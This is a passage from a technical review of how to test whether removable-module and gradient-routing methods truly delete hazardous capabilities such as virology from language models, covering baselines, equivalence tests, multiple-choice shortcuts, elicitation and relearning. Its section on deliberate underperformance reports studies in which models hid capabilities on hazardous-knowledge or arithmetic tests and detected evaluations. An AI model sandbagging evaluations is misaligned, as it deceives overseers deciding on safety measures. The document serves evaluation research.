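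The filtered models also differ from GRAM in more than the forget data, because GRAM was trained on all four domains and each filtered model on at most one. A strict test of virology removal would need a baseline trained on everything except virology.

### SGTM and two imperfect filters

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters in their experiment on Wikipedia biology. The weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The strict filter also removed the articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same losses, as a share of its full training compute.

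| Method | Biology | Neighbouring topics | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, after ablation | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |

These percentages are not on the same scale as GRAM's compute ratios, because Shilov and colleagues fitted their curve to four fully trained models of different sizes rather than to checkpoints from a single run. The smallest model used about 1.8% of the largest model's compute, so the 1% for SGTM lies just outside the range they measured.

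The SGTM model did worse at biology than either filtered model. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect labels, saying that the weak-filter model learned the biology in medical articles normally while SGTM absorbed some of it into the module. The results for neighbouring topics fit this explanation, because the SGTM model retained much more knowledge of them than the strict-filter model but still did worse at biology than the weak-filter model.

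But SGTM was also worse at general topics than both filtered models, so some of its poor performance on biology could come from weaker learning overall. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared the models throughout training. At any given loss on general topics, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filtered model, and they found the same pattern when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead. This comparison matches the models on general ability, but it pairs a finished SGTM model with filtered models that are still in training, when the training steps are larger.

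The drop from 93% to 62% on neighbouring topics may come partly from the intended removal of biology from medical articles and partly from damage to medical knowledge that has little to do with biology. To tell the two effects apart, the baseline would need a filter that removes individual passages on biology and keeps the rest of each article.

Shilov and colleagues knew which stories in their bilingual dataset were in Spanish, so they could train a baseline on perfectly filtered data. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the ablated SGTM model had almost the same loss on Spanish as this baseline.

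### NULLs and the facts a model can infer

In their tests of NULLs, Ghosal and colleagues looked at individual facts instead of average loss. They used GPT-5 to turn sentences from Wikipedia into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. For each question $q$ they computed a score called the truth ratio:

$$\text{TR}=\frac{P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\tilde a\in A}P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

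Here $A$ is the set of wrong answers, $\hat a$ is the right answer in slightly different words, and the exponents adjust for answer length. If the ratio is above 1, the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the average wrong answer, and Ghosal and colleagues count the fact as known.

Shared facts are those that appear in several articles. To classify a fact that appears in only one article, Ghosal and colleagues test a model retrained without that article. The fact is *unique* if the model gets it wrong and *inferred* if the model gets it right. The model must have worked out an inferred fact from other text, just as someone who knows a village is in Bavaria can guess which language an article about its school would mention.

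When the article's own sinks were turned off, the NULLs model lost most of the unique facts and kept the inferred and shared ones. It closely matched the retrained model in all three groups. Two post-hoc unlearning methods did much worse, damaging facts from similar articles about as fast as facts from the target article.

Sorting the facts this way may bias the comparison slightly. A fact counts as unique if the retrained model gets it wrong, so some facts are in that group only because this particular training run happened to miss them. A second model retrained without the article would get some of these right and would miss some of the inferred ones. It would be fairer to sort the facts with one retrained model and compare the ablated model with another.

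Questions about inferred facts cannot detect leakage, because the baseline model can answer them without ever having been exposed to the hazardous material. If the ablated model gets them wrong, it is probably damaged. Testing for removal therefore requires questions that the ordinary model can answer and the baseline cannot. Testing whether the ablated model is dangerous also requires questions about inferred facts, because a dangerous fact is equally useful to a user whether the model learned it from a virology paper or worked it out from a textbook.

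Ghosal and colleagues also compared models with different numbers of sinks, all trained on a quarter of Wikipedia. When articles shared more of their sinks, the model with the sinks off had slightly more knowledge than the retrained model, which suggests some leakage into the backbone. Without the retrained model, this small amount of extra knowledge could have been mistaken for ordinary inference.

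The Harry Potter test used two models with one billion weights each. The first was trained on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven books, and the second on the web text alone. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the first model matched the second in its loss on the books and its answers to 200 questions. But web pages discuss Harry Potter too, so the second model had presumably learned something about the characters. It was a good baseline for testing whether what the first model learned from the books had been removed, but not for testing whether all its knowledge of Harry Potter had been removed.

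### When the baseline is at fault

Every filtered baseline depends on its filter. The classifier that missed 2% of hazardous biology text comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a study of data filtering for models with public weights. In a very large corpus, that 2% could still be a lot of text. Roland and colleagues labeled text by dataset, counting virology papers from one archive as hazardous and educational web pages as general. Some of those web pages probably discuss viruses, and if so, both GRAM and the filtered models learned from them. The comparison would then show whether ablation had removed what GRAM learned from the papers, but it would not detect any virology that both models had learned from the web pages.

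An ablated model can score lower on the forget data than a baseline trained on filtered data. This may be because the baseline learned from text the filter missed, while the ablated model had moved some of that learning into its deleted module. The ablated model may also just be worse at everything. In the story experiment, GRAM scored 0.61 and the baseline 0.65, but GRAM also scored slightly lower on general stories, which could explain the gap. When half the labels are missing, a large lead over filtering mostly shows that the filtered model has become a bad baseline.

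A developer can test the baseline by training several versions of it, each with a different, known amount of forget data left in. The developer can then plot their scores against these amounts and extend the line to zero to estimate the score of a model trained on no forget data. Shilov and colleagues trained a similar series of models to measure leakage. To test a baseline this way, the developer would also need to estimate how much hazardous text the filter missed, for example by having experts read a random sample of the text it let through.

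### Showing that two models are equivalent

Even with a perfect baseline, the two scores will never be identical. Finding no statistically significant difference between them is not enough to accept the ablated model, because a test can miss a difference when the data are too noisy. In the table of results for the children's stories, MaxEnt scored 0.840 on the removed topics and filtering scored 0.780. With three independent runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.15. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, and MaxEnt would pass even though Roland and colleagues concluded that it only suppresses capabilities.

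An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the other side. The developer first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test starts by assuming that the true difference is at least that large, and the models count as equivalent only if the data rule this out. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average scores of the ablated model and the baseline over many training runs, the claim to establish is

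$$-\delta<\mu_A-\mu_B<\delta$$

This holds at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Noisy data make the interval wider and the test harder to pass. The developer has to fix the margin $\delta$ before seeing the results, because a developer who chooses it afterwards can always make it wide enough to pass.

Roland and colleagues report confidence intervals for each method but no equivalence test, though their table allows a rough one. GRAM scored 0.014 lower than filtering on the removed stories, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to just above zero. The two would count as equivalent with a margin of 0.05 but not with a margin of 0.02.

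The right margin depends on how much there was to remove. The ordinary model scores 1 by definition and the filtered models scored 0.78, so the removed stories accounted for 0.22. A margin of 0.05 would allow almost a quarter of that to remain. But the upper end of the interval is close to zero, so these runs provide little evidence that GRAM kept more than filtering did. It is less clear whether GRAM fell below the baseline, which could mean damage.

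Three runs per method allow only a coarse test. If the scores of both methods vary from run to run with a standard deviation $\sigma$, the 90% interval for the difference extends about $1.7\sigma$ to each side, and a margin smaller than that can hardly ever be met. With ten runs each, the interval extends about $0.8\sigma$ to each side. A single run per method gives no estimate of $\sigma$. More test questions don't solve this problem, because even a thousand questions put to one pair of models measure only that pair.

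Averages can also hide a failure in one domain. If GRAM removed three domains completely but left some virology capability, its average over the four might still fall within the margin. A developer who wants to claim that the virology capability is gone has to run the test on virology alone.

### When a full-size baseline costs too much

Anthropic calls the cost of training a separate filtered version of a frontier model prohibitive, and avoiding that cost is the main reason for using GRAM. But the best evidence that GRAM works on a frontier model would require training the filtered version anyway, and a developer who had paid for that could offer the filtered model to ordinary users instead of the ablated one.

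An option that takes less compute is to train pairs of smaller models, one ablated and one filtered, at several sizes. If the difference between them follows a steady trend, the developer can extrapolate it to the full-size model. Roland and colleagues trained such pairs with up to 5 billion weights, but only once each at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion, they also changed how GRAM combines gradients, without adjusting how often it trained on hazardous text. GRAM's score on the retained domain then jumped above the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute the jump to this change, so it is little evidence of how size affects the score. A developer can use such a trend to predict the full-size result only if the training procedure is the same at every size.

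The developer could also train both versions at full size for part of the planned run, say the first tenth of the steps, and compare them at that point. This tests the real architecture and data, but early results may not predict later ones. The module may not have specialised yet, or it may still have spare capacity that later training will use up.

If the developer leaves all hazardous text until late in training, a copy of the model saved just before that point is a never-exposed baseline that takes almost no extra compute. As with LoRA, the copy will have had less general training than the finished model, so the developer would need to train it on general text for a while longer. GRAM mixes in hazardous text from the start, so none of its checkpoints could be used as this baseline. Training on hazardous text late might also make the full model less capable in the domain, and Shilov and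 colleagues cite evidence that models learn less from text added after pretraining.

For some questions, the developer wouldn't need a second model. Before training, they could add documents to the forget data that contain invented facts chosen at random, such as the melting points of compounds that don't exist. No other text could help a model guess these, so a never-exposed model would do no better than chance. If the ablated model did better, some of the planted knowledge must have leaked into the part of the model that was kept. This would test only isolated facts, though, and a model could lose all of them and still be able to plan an experiment.

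## When the ablated model fails a test, is the capability missing or is the model damaged or holding back?

An ablated model may score low on a virology test because it lacks the knowledge, or because ablation damaged abilities it needs for every kind of text. It may also give certain words extremely low probabilities, or be unable to answer questions in the test's format. A sufficiently capable model could even underperform on purpose. Comparing the ablated model with a never-exposed baseline doesn't show which of these causes is responsible, because the baseline had no neurons removed.

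### Damage from the ablation itself

The experiment in which Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology words in a 0.7-billion-weight model shows how easily damage can be mistaken for removal. The hazardous text came from the biology papers collected for WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a widely used benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and the general text came from educational web pages. The table gives the loss at each stage, with the rise over the original loss in brackets.

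| Text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Hazardous biology without the 20 routed words | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

A rise of 1.687 means that the probability of the correct next token fell, on (geometric) average, to less than a fifth of what it had been. On general web pages the probability fell to a seventh, and both losses rose by about two thirds of their starting value. At this stage the model had become bad at predicting text of both kinds, so the first row alone doesn't show that the biology was gone.

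Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the ablated model for 32 steps on general web pages to repair it, then for 20 steps on two hazardous documents. They report the lowest loss on held-out hazardous text during those 20 steps. At that point, the probability of the correct token was about 17% below its original value on hazardous text and 3% below it on general text.

This remaining gap is better evidence than the drop straight after ablation, because training on hazardous documents should undo the most superficial kinds of suppression. Still, the repair could have produced part of the gap, since it used 32 steps of general text, while the retraining used only two hazardous documents. Even if ablation had damaged performance on both kinds of text equally, performance on general text would probably have recovered further. The table doesn't report results between the repair and the retraining, so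 it's also unclear how much of the model's biology ability returned before it trained on any biology text.

The comparison is only with the same model before ablation, because there was no never-exposed model of this size. Another useful control would be to delete the same number of unrelated neurons from an ordinary model and repair it in the same way. If that model also ended up 0.15 further behind on biology than on general text, the gap in the table would not be evidence about virology.

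Correcting for damage can change the result of a comparison. Cloud and colleagues trained their smaller model on children's stories, with every forget story labelled. After retraining, loss on the forget stories was higher with Expand-Route-Ablate than with the post-hoc method RMU, but the two methods performed equally after correction for the Expand-Route-Ablate model's general decline.

Shilov and colleagues also compared models at equal general ability in their bilingual experiment. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished SGTM model was about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training, but worse at Spanish. A general decline therefore cannot explain the whole difference in Spanish.

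### Calibrating the output probabilities

Ablation can make the probabilities of Spanish words so low that a model may even look worse than one that guesses blindly. The SGTM models choose among 50,257 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would give a loss of 10.8.

Shilov and colleagues therefore calibrate each model before they read off the loss. A language model first computes a raw score $z_t$ for every token $t$ and then turns the scores into probabilities. Calibration adds one adjustable number $b_t$ per token:

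$$p(t\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_t(x)+b_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u(x)+b_u}}$$

The adjustment $b_t$ doesn't depend on the preceding text $x$, so it can make a word more common overall but can't help the model predict where the word belongs. Shilov and colleagues choose the adjustments that minimise the loss on forget data plus 100 times the loss on retain data. The factor of 100 keeps the calibration from improving Spanish by making English worse.

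Suppose an ablated model gives the word "scission" a probability of one in 10,000 where it belongs and one in 100 million elsewhere. The model distinguishes the right places from the wrong ones, even though its loss of 9.2 on the word looks like ignorance. Multiplying the odds of the word by 1,000 everywhere raises its probability to 0.09 in the right places, for a loss of 2.4, and to only one in 100,000 elsewhere. If the model had given the word the same tiny probability everywhere, no such adjustment could have made it likelier in the right places than elsewhere.

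Calibration is thus a mild form of elicitation, since it uses forget data to get more out of the model. To keep the comparison fair, Shilov and colleagues also calibrated the filtered models on forget data, including models that had never trained on such data. But calibration reveals only knowledge that still affects the raw scores, so it would have revealed nothing in the network with the 1,000 invented compounds.

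### Reading the loss token by token

A model's average loss can rise because it got slightly worse at predicting many tokens or much worse at predicting a few. If a text has 100 tokens with a loss of 2 each, and the loss on two of them jumps to 20, the average rises to 2.36. The average would be the same if the loss on every token rose by 0.36. When only two tokens account for the rise, the model might have lost only the ability to predict those two words.

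To rule this out, Shilov and colleagues plotted the losses of individual tokens on biology articles. Compared with the filtered models, SGTM had more tokens with moderately high losses, but no long tail of extreme losses. Cloud and colleagues left out the 20 routed words for the same reason.

Roland and colleagues checked GRAM word by word to show where in a sentence removing a module did damage. Removal mainly raised the loss on a few specialised terms, and the loss on those terms returned to normal when the module was turned back on.

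Roland and colleagues chose the three sentences to illustrate the effect, so they are not a random sample. A bigger problem is that the post-hoc method MaxEnt produced the same pattern, even though fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. In the story about the strange whirring sound, the MaxEnt model left out the alien spaceship, as the other models did, and had the boy go to look at a pantry. Such checks can show that an intervention was narrow and left the model able to write, but they can't distinguish a model that has lost a topic from one that merely avoids it.

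### Multiple-choice questions and their shortcuts

Accuracy on questions with definite answers is closer than loss to what a user wants from a model, but the multiple-choice format introduces its own errors. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They also found that three large language models, given the options without the question, each picked the right one more than half the time.

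All three models got the same 405 questions right in this way. If they had been guessing independently, that would have happened on about 20 questions. The developer of one of the three says its training data ended before the benchmark came out, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain that model's score. O'Brien and colleagues then scored their own 6.9-billion-weight models separately on these 405 questions and on the other 868. They had trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text without most of the hazardous biology.

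| Training text | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 73% | 43% |
| Weaker filter | 41% | 57% | 34% |
| Stronger filter | 40% | 49% | 35% |

On the full benchmark, the filtered models score about 15 points above guessing, so they seem to keep a fair amount of hazardous knowledge. Without the shortcut questions, they score only 9 or 10 points above guessing. A developer who used the full benchmark could therefore mistake an ablated model's test-taking skill for leakage.

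Some of the 405 "shortcut" questions may partly test real knowledge, though. Filtering lowered scores on them by 16 to 24 points, but by only about 9 on the others. Pure test-taking tricks shouldn't depend so much on biology text. Perhaps a model that knows the subject can often recognise the one true statement among four, even without seeing the question. If so, dropping these questions also discards some evidence of what the model knows.

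To address this problem, O'Brien and colleagues added a second test that never shows the model the options side by side. They put each possible answer after the question separately, measured the probability the model assigned to it, corrected for length, and counted the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. This works only for questions that make sense without the list of options, so they excluded those with answers such as "all of the above" and kept 1,076. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this test.

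The question format even affected which safeguard looked better. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. On multiple-choice questions, it suppressed the knowledge slightly better than filtering did, but on the fill-in version it did slightly worse. In another test, they altered the filtered models' activations, without changing the weights, until the models answered 32 practice questions correctly. This raised scores on new multiple-choice questions by a surprising amount but did not help on the fill-in version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the altered activations made the models better at multiple choice rather than at biology.

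Fill-in tests can err in the other direction, because a model may retain a fact but assign a low probability to the test's wording of the answer, especially if ablation has disturbed its output probabilities. A developer who wants to claim removal should therefore worry most about false failures, and would need to show that the ablated model still does well on harmless questions in the same format.

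### Loss, questions and tasks

Small models make such tests difficult. Shilov and colleagues didn't use WMDP because their models were too small for the results to mean anything. If a model scores 25% before ablation, a score of 25% afterwards is no evidence of removal. Shilov and colleagues relied on loss to measure what their language models had forgotten, as did Cloud and colleagues. Roland and colleagues did too, apart from the sample stories, and they point out that loss strongly predicts performance on other tests but may not give a complete picture.

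A change in loss can overstate or understate the change in what a model can do. Suppose the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and no wrong answer gets more than 0.1. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.92, but a model that always gives its most probable answer still gets the question right. On long tasks, a small rise in loss can mean a large drop in the success rate. If a laboratory procedure has 20 steps and a model gets each one right with a probability of 0.95, it completes the procedure 36% of the time. At 0.85 per step, it succeeds only 4% of the time.

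Ghosal and colleagues came closer to testing tasks with their fill-in questions about Wikipedia and Harry Potter. They also gave their NULLs model four standard tests of reasoning and science knowledge. It averaged 56.0%, against 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. This shows that the design does little harm to general ability, but the tests were unrelated to the removed articles. O'Brien and colleagues did use questions about hazardous biology, but they tested filtered models, not ablated ones.

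None of these five studies tested whether a model could carry out a hazardous task from beginning to end. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP measures factual knowledge, while the capability may also require interpreting images and using tools. Their models, and all the ablated ones, would probably have failed such a task with or without the hazardous training text, so the test would have been uninformative. Such a test is useful only if the model can do the task with its removable module in place.

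### Prompts that get more out of the model

Elicitation without further training means looking for the prompt that brings out the model's best performance. The simplest way is to put worked examples before the question. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 question-answer pairs that were not in the test. The model can copy the format of these examples, so it no longer fails just because it doesn't know how to format an answer. With these examples, the filtered models still answered fewer questions correctly than the unfiltered one, but more than the models with circuit breaking.

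Rephrasing test questions helps when a model has learned to avoid a topic only in its usual wording. Shilov and colleagues cite work in which rephrased questions recovered knowledge that post-hoc unlearning seemed to have erased. An ablated model hasn't been trained to avoid anything, so there is less reason to expect rephrasing to recover knowledge from it. Rephrasing is still worthwhile, because a particular wording can make a question hard for reasons unrelated to the subject.

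Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so repeated sampling can make a rare success almost certain. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300. If all 300 attempts fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that the success rate for that prompt and task is below 1%. How much this matters depends on how easily the user can recognise a success. Someone who can try 10,000 versions of a piece of attack code until one works needs only a tiny success rate, while someone who has to test each suggestion in a laboratory needs a much higher one.

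A more aggressive approach is to have a program search for the prompt. The usual method starts with an arbitrary string of tokens, uses gradients to find replacements that make the desired output more probable, keeps the best one and repeats many times. The weights never change, and the resulting prompt is often gibberish. Ghosal and colleagues used this method to try to extract passages of the Harry Potter books from a NULLs model whose Harry Potter sinks were off.

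With enough freedom, such a search can make a model produce text it has never encountered, because the prompt itself can carry the information. Ghosal and colleagues therefore used the adversarial compression ratio:

$$\text{ACR}=\frac{\text{length of the reproduced text}}{\text{length of the shortest prompt that produces it}}$$

If the shortest prompt that produces a 60-token passage has 12 tokens, the ratio is 5, and most of the passage must have come from the model. If the shortest prompt has 80 tokens, the ratio is 0.75, and the prompt may have supplied the whole passage. The ratio also needs a baseline, because an ordinary sentence can have a high ratio in any model that is good at English. With the sinks off, the NULLs model had about the same ratio as a model trained without the books.

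This is stronger evidence than a failure on ordinary questions, but a search never tries every prompt, so the shortest prompt it finds may be longer than the shortest that exists. The true ratio could therefore be higher than the measured one. The method also requires a fixed target text. That suits a copyrighted book, but a hazardous plan can be written in many ways, and the tester may not have a correct version to use as the target.

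Whatever the method, evaluators should put the same effort into the ablated model and the baseline, because worked examples and optimised prompts can teach a model something about the test, and repeated guesses eventually hit the right answer. A success counts as evidence of leakage only if the baseline succeeds less often under the same treatment. Pasting the missing facts into the prompt gives the model even more help, and tests what it can do with knowledge it has just been given.

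### Deliberate underperformance

All these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can once the tester finds the right prompt. But a model can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and the models did so while keeping up their scores on harmless questions.

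Other experiments didn't include such an instruction. Meinke and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models an arithmetic test along with a document stating that a high score would lead to the unlearning of their arithmetic skills. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored lower than they did without that threat. The situation was artificial and the document spelled out the motive, so the result shows that models can do this but doesn't measure how often they do it in practice. Still, the setup is worryingly similar to the case here, where a developer tests a model to decide whether a capability must be removed.

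A model that underperforms only on tests also has to detect that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. A set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous viruses must be among the easier tests to detect.

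A failed test is weaker evidence that a capability is gone if the model might be hiding it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without the capability always fails, and a model that has it and tries its best fails 5% of the time. A failure is then 20 times as likely if the capability is gone. If there is a 20% chance that a model with the capability would hide it, such a model would fail 24% of the time overall, so a failure is only about four times as likely if the capability is gone. If the chance of hiding is 50%, a failure is less than twice as likely. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because a model that hides the capability would fail those too.

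Sandbagging is a very unlikely explanation for the results on ablated models so far, because those models were small, had no training as assistants, and mostly predicted ordinary text. These reasons don't apply to a large model that is later trained as an assistant, and Roland and colleagues don't know how such training would interact with GRAM's modules. Refusals could also hide leaked knowledge, without any intent to deceive.

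A developer can reduce both problems by testing the ablated model before it learns to act as an assistant, but this would miss anything that changes later. Measuring the loss on ordinary documents also gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Further training is harder for a model to resist than a test, and researchers have used it to recover skills from models that had learned to hide them unless the prompt contained a password.

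## How much further training brings the capability back?

In a relearning test, a developer fine-tunes the ablated model on some of the forget data and measures how quickly its performance returns on the rest. If the remaining weights still store the capability and only the last link to the output is missing, a little training should restore it. The network with the 1,000 invented compounds is an extreme case, since one training step on a single compound improved its answers about all the others. The test also imitates a real attack, because anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model, and some developers let customers fine-tune models on the developer's servers.

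Relearning tests are hard to interpret because fine-tuning can also teach a model virology it never knew. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with the usual tests. If a model recovers the capability after 50 steps, you can't tell from that number alone whether the information was hidden in the weights or absent from them.

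A tester can distinguish recovered capability from newly learned capability by measuring performance on something the fine-tuning data could not have taught. The tester can also give the same fine-tuning to a baseline model that was never exposed to the hazardous material, then subtract the baseline's improvement.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start with a set of independent facts, so knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. They apply an unlearning method to the whole set, then split it at random into training facts and test facts. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the training facts and ask it about the test facts. This fine-tuning can't teach the test facts, but it can undo a learned tendency to avoid the subject. Because the unlearning treated both groups alike, any test facts the model still stores should come back along with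 the training facts.

For a single fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, Deeb and Roger define removal exactly. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if and only if the mutual information between the final weights and the answer is zero:

$$I\bigl(U(\theta);Y\bigr)=0$$

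In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. This is close to the baseline standard, applied to one fact at a time. High accuracy on the test facts proves that the mutual information is high, but accuracy near chance only makes low mutual information probable.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The facts came from four sets of multiple-choice questions: the years of major 20th-century events, a general-knowledge benchmark divided into subject areas with little overlap, the WMDP hazard questions with overlapping ones removed, and invented birthdays of invented people. Each run used 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning and testing, so that a model could not pass by avoiding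 one format. They tried six learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and kept the best.

They tested RMU and two other post-hoc methods. One of these, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the forget data worse and the retain data better. The other trains it on wrong answers. For their main results, Deeb and Roger considered only unlearning that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain data. They scored each result as

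$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

with both accuracies measured on the test facts. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Most of the information was therefore still in the weights.

The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, which gives 25% on questions with four options. Suppose that after the fine-tuning, the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model scores 70.4%. The recovery rate is 88%, but subtracting the 25 points for guessing from both scores lowers it to 83%. A model that knew nothing would have an uncorrected recovery rate of 31%. The correction doesn't change the conclusion about post-hoc unlearning, but it would matter for an ablated model whose recovery rate was 40%.

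Deeb and Roger used the birthdays to check that fine-tuning doesn't teach the test facts. They took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, fine-tuned it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, which is a little above chance, but this is the highest of several results, and the margin of error for these accuracies is up to 5.5 points.

The birthdays also gave a different result from the other facts. The model had to learn them by fine-tuning before it could unlearn them, and two of the three unlearning methods then had recovery rates below 35%. If the model had known nearly all the birthdays, that is hardly better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easy to reverse. A developer who tests a removable module with invented facts should therefore put them in the pretraining data, since adding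 them later could make removal look easier than it is.

To check that the method finds hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to contain some. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, until the model got 98% right. They then ran the unlearning on only the second half, so the first half still held the birthdays. The unlearning also had to preserve other invented birthdays, so the model could not just avoid the subject. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and stayed at 82% on the others. Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest of them back up to 83%.

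The test could still miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, because restoring one fact would then not restore the others. It also works only for facts, and a hazardous capability is partly a skill. Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as programming is hard to split into independent halves. The experiments on removable modules all measured loss on other texts from the same domain instead of testing independent facts. Those texts share vocabulary and content with the texts used for fine-tuning, so the experiments need a baseline model that was never exposed to the domain.

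### How little training uncovers a hidden skill

Research on deliberately hidden skills gives an idea of how fast a capability should return if ablation only suppressed it. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the skill fully without the password, and it could also unlock skills hidden behind other passwords. Reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, often worked too when the researchers had no demonstrations but could score the model's answers.

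Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, used circuit breaking to lock the hidden skill, which made it harder to recover. Prompting still recovered the skill on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. An ablated model that fails every prompt could therefore still have a skill that fine-tuning would uncover.

Donoway and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that fine-tuning only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning thousands to tens of thousands of weights could close 95% of it. This suggests another way to tell whether fine-tuning uncovered a capability or taught it. A hundred 16-bit weights hold 1,600 bits in total, or 200 bytes, which is about two lines of text. If such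 a small change restores performance on a broad set of virology questions, the model must have already contained the virology knowledge.

These results make quick recovery a good warning sign, but they don't show that slow recovery means the capability is gone. In all three studies, most of the network could still do the task, and training only had to change when or how it did so. Recovery may be slower when a capability has leaked from a removable module. If the remaining weights hold only scattered fragments of it, fine-tuning would have to rebuild what was deleted, and the fragments would only give it a head start.

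### Subtracting what a never-exposed model learns

To detect a head start, the tester gives the ablated model $A$ and the never-exposed baseline $B$ the same fine-tuning. Let $P(n)$ be a model's performance on held-out forget data after fine-tuning on $n$ tokens. Excess recovery is what the ablated model gains beyond what the baseline gains:

$$E(n)=\bigl[P_A(n)-P_A(0)\bigr]-\bigl[P_B(n)-P_B(0)\bigr]$$

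Roland and colleagues don't calculate this quantity, but their results on children's stories include the numbers needed to do so. They fine-tuned each 26-million-weight model for 75 steps on 128 short sequences from each removed topic. In the table, performance is measured as the compute ratio, and the data-filtered models are the baseline.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Recovery | Excess recovery | Final gap to filtering |
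|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.780 | 0.870 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| GRAM | 0.766 | 0.855 | 0.089 | −0.001 | −0.015 |
| LoRA | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.082 | −0.008 | −0.096 |
| MaxEnt | 0.840 | 0.983 | 0.143 | 0.053 | 0.113 |
| DEMix | 0.257 | 0.302 | 0.045 | −0.045 | −0.568 |

GRAM rose from 0.766 to 0.855, but the filtered baseline models, which had never trained on the removed topics, gained just as much. GRAM's rise therefore does not by itself show that hidden knowledge came back. The LoRA models, whose weights had also never learned from these topics, gained as much too. MaxEnt gained about 1.5 times as much and ended almost level with an ordinary model.

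Excess recovery alone can miss leakage that is already visible before the fine-tuning. If an ablated model starts well above the baseline and both then improve equally, the excess is zero, although the ablated model knows more throughout. The final gap includes both effects:

$$P_A(n)-P_B(n)=\bigl[P_A(0)-P_B(0)\bigr]+E(n)$$

MaxEnt's final gap of 0.113 consists of 0.060 that was there before the fine-tuning and 0.053 that the fine-tuning uncovered. The 90% confidence interval for this gap runs from about 0.06 to 0.17, so three training runs were enough to show that MaxEnt had left some of the capability in place, which they had not been before the fine-tuning. For GRAM, the interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.01.

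The choice of scale matters when the models start far apart. DEMix regained only half as many points as filtering, but its ratio rose by 18% of its starting value, compared with 12% for filtering. It therefore relearned more slowly than a never-exposed model when measured in points, but faster when measured as a percentage of the starting value. GRAM and filtering started almost level and both rose by 12%, so the choice of scale doesn't change how they compare. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by fixing the scale in advance or comparing models with similar starting points.

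Roland and colleagues also varied the number of removable story topics from 4 to 20. The average ratio on removed topics was between 0.65 and 0.74 before fine-tuning and between 0.71 and 0.84 afterwards. They included no filtered models for comparison, so these figures don't show whether more modules lead to more hidden knowledge.

### Relearning biology and Harry Potter

Shilov and colleagues counted how many training steps their Wikipedia models needed to recover. They fine-tuned all the weights on equal amounts of biology and other text, with about 260,000 biology tokens in each step, until the biology loss was as low as the ordinary model's.

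| Model | Steps to reach the ordinary model's biology loss | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
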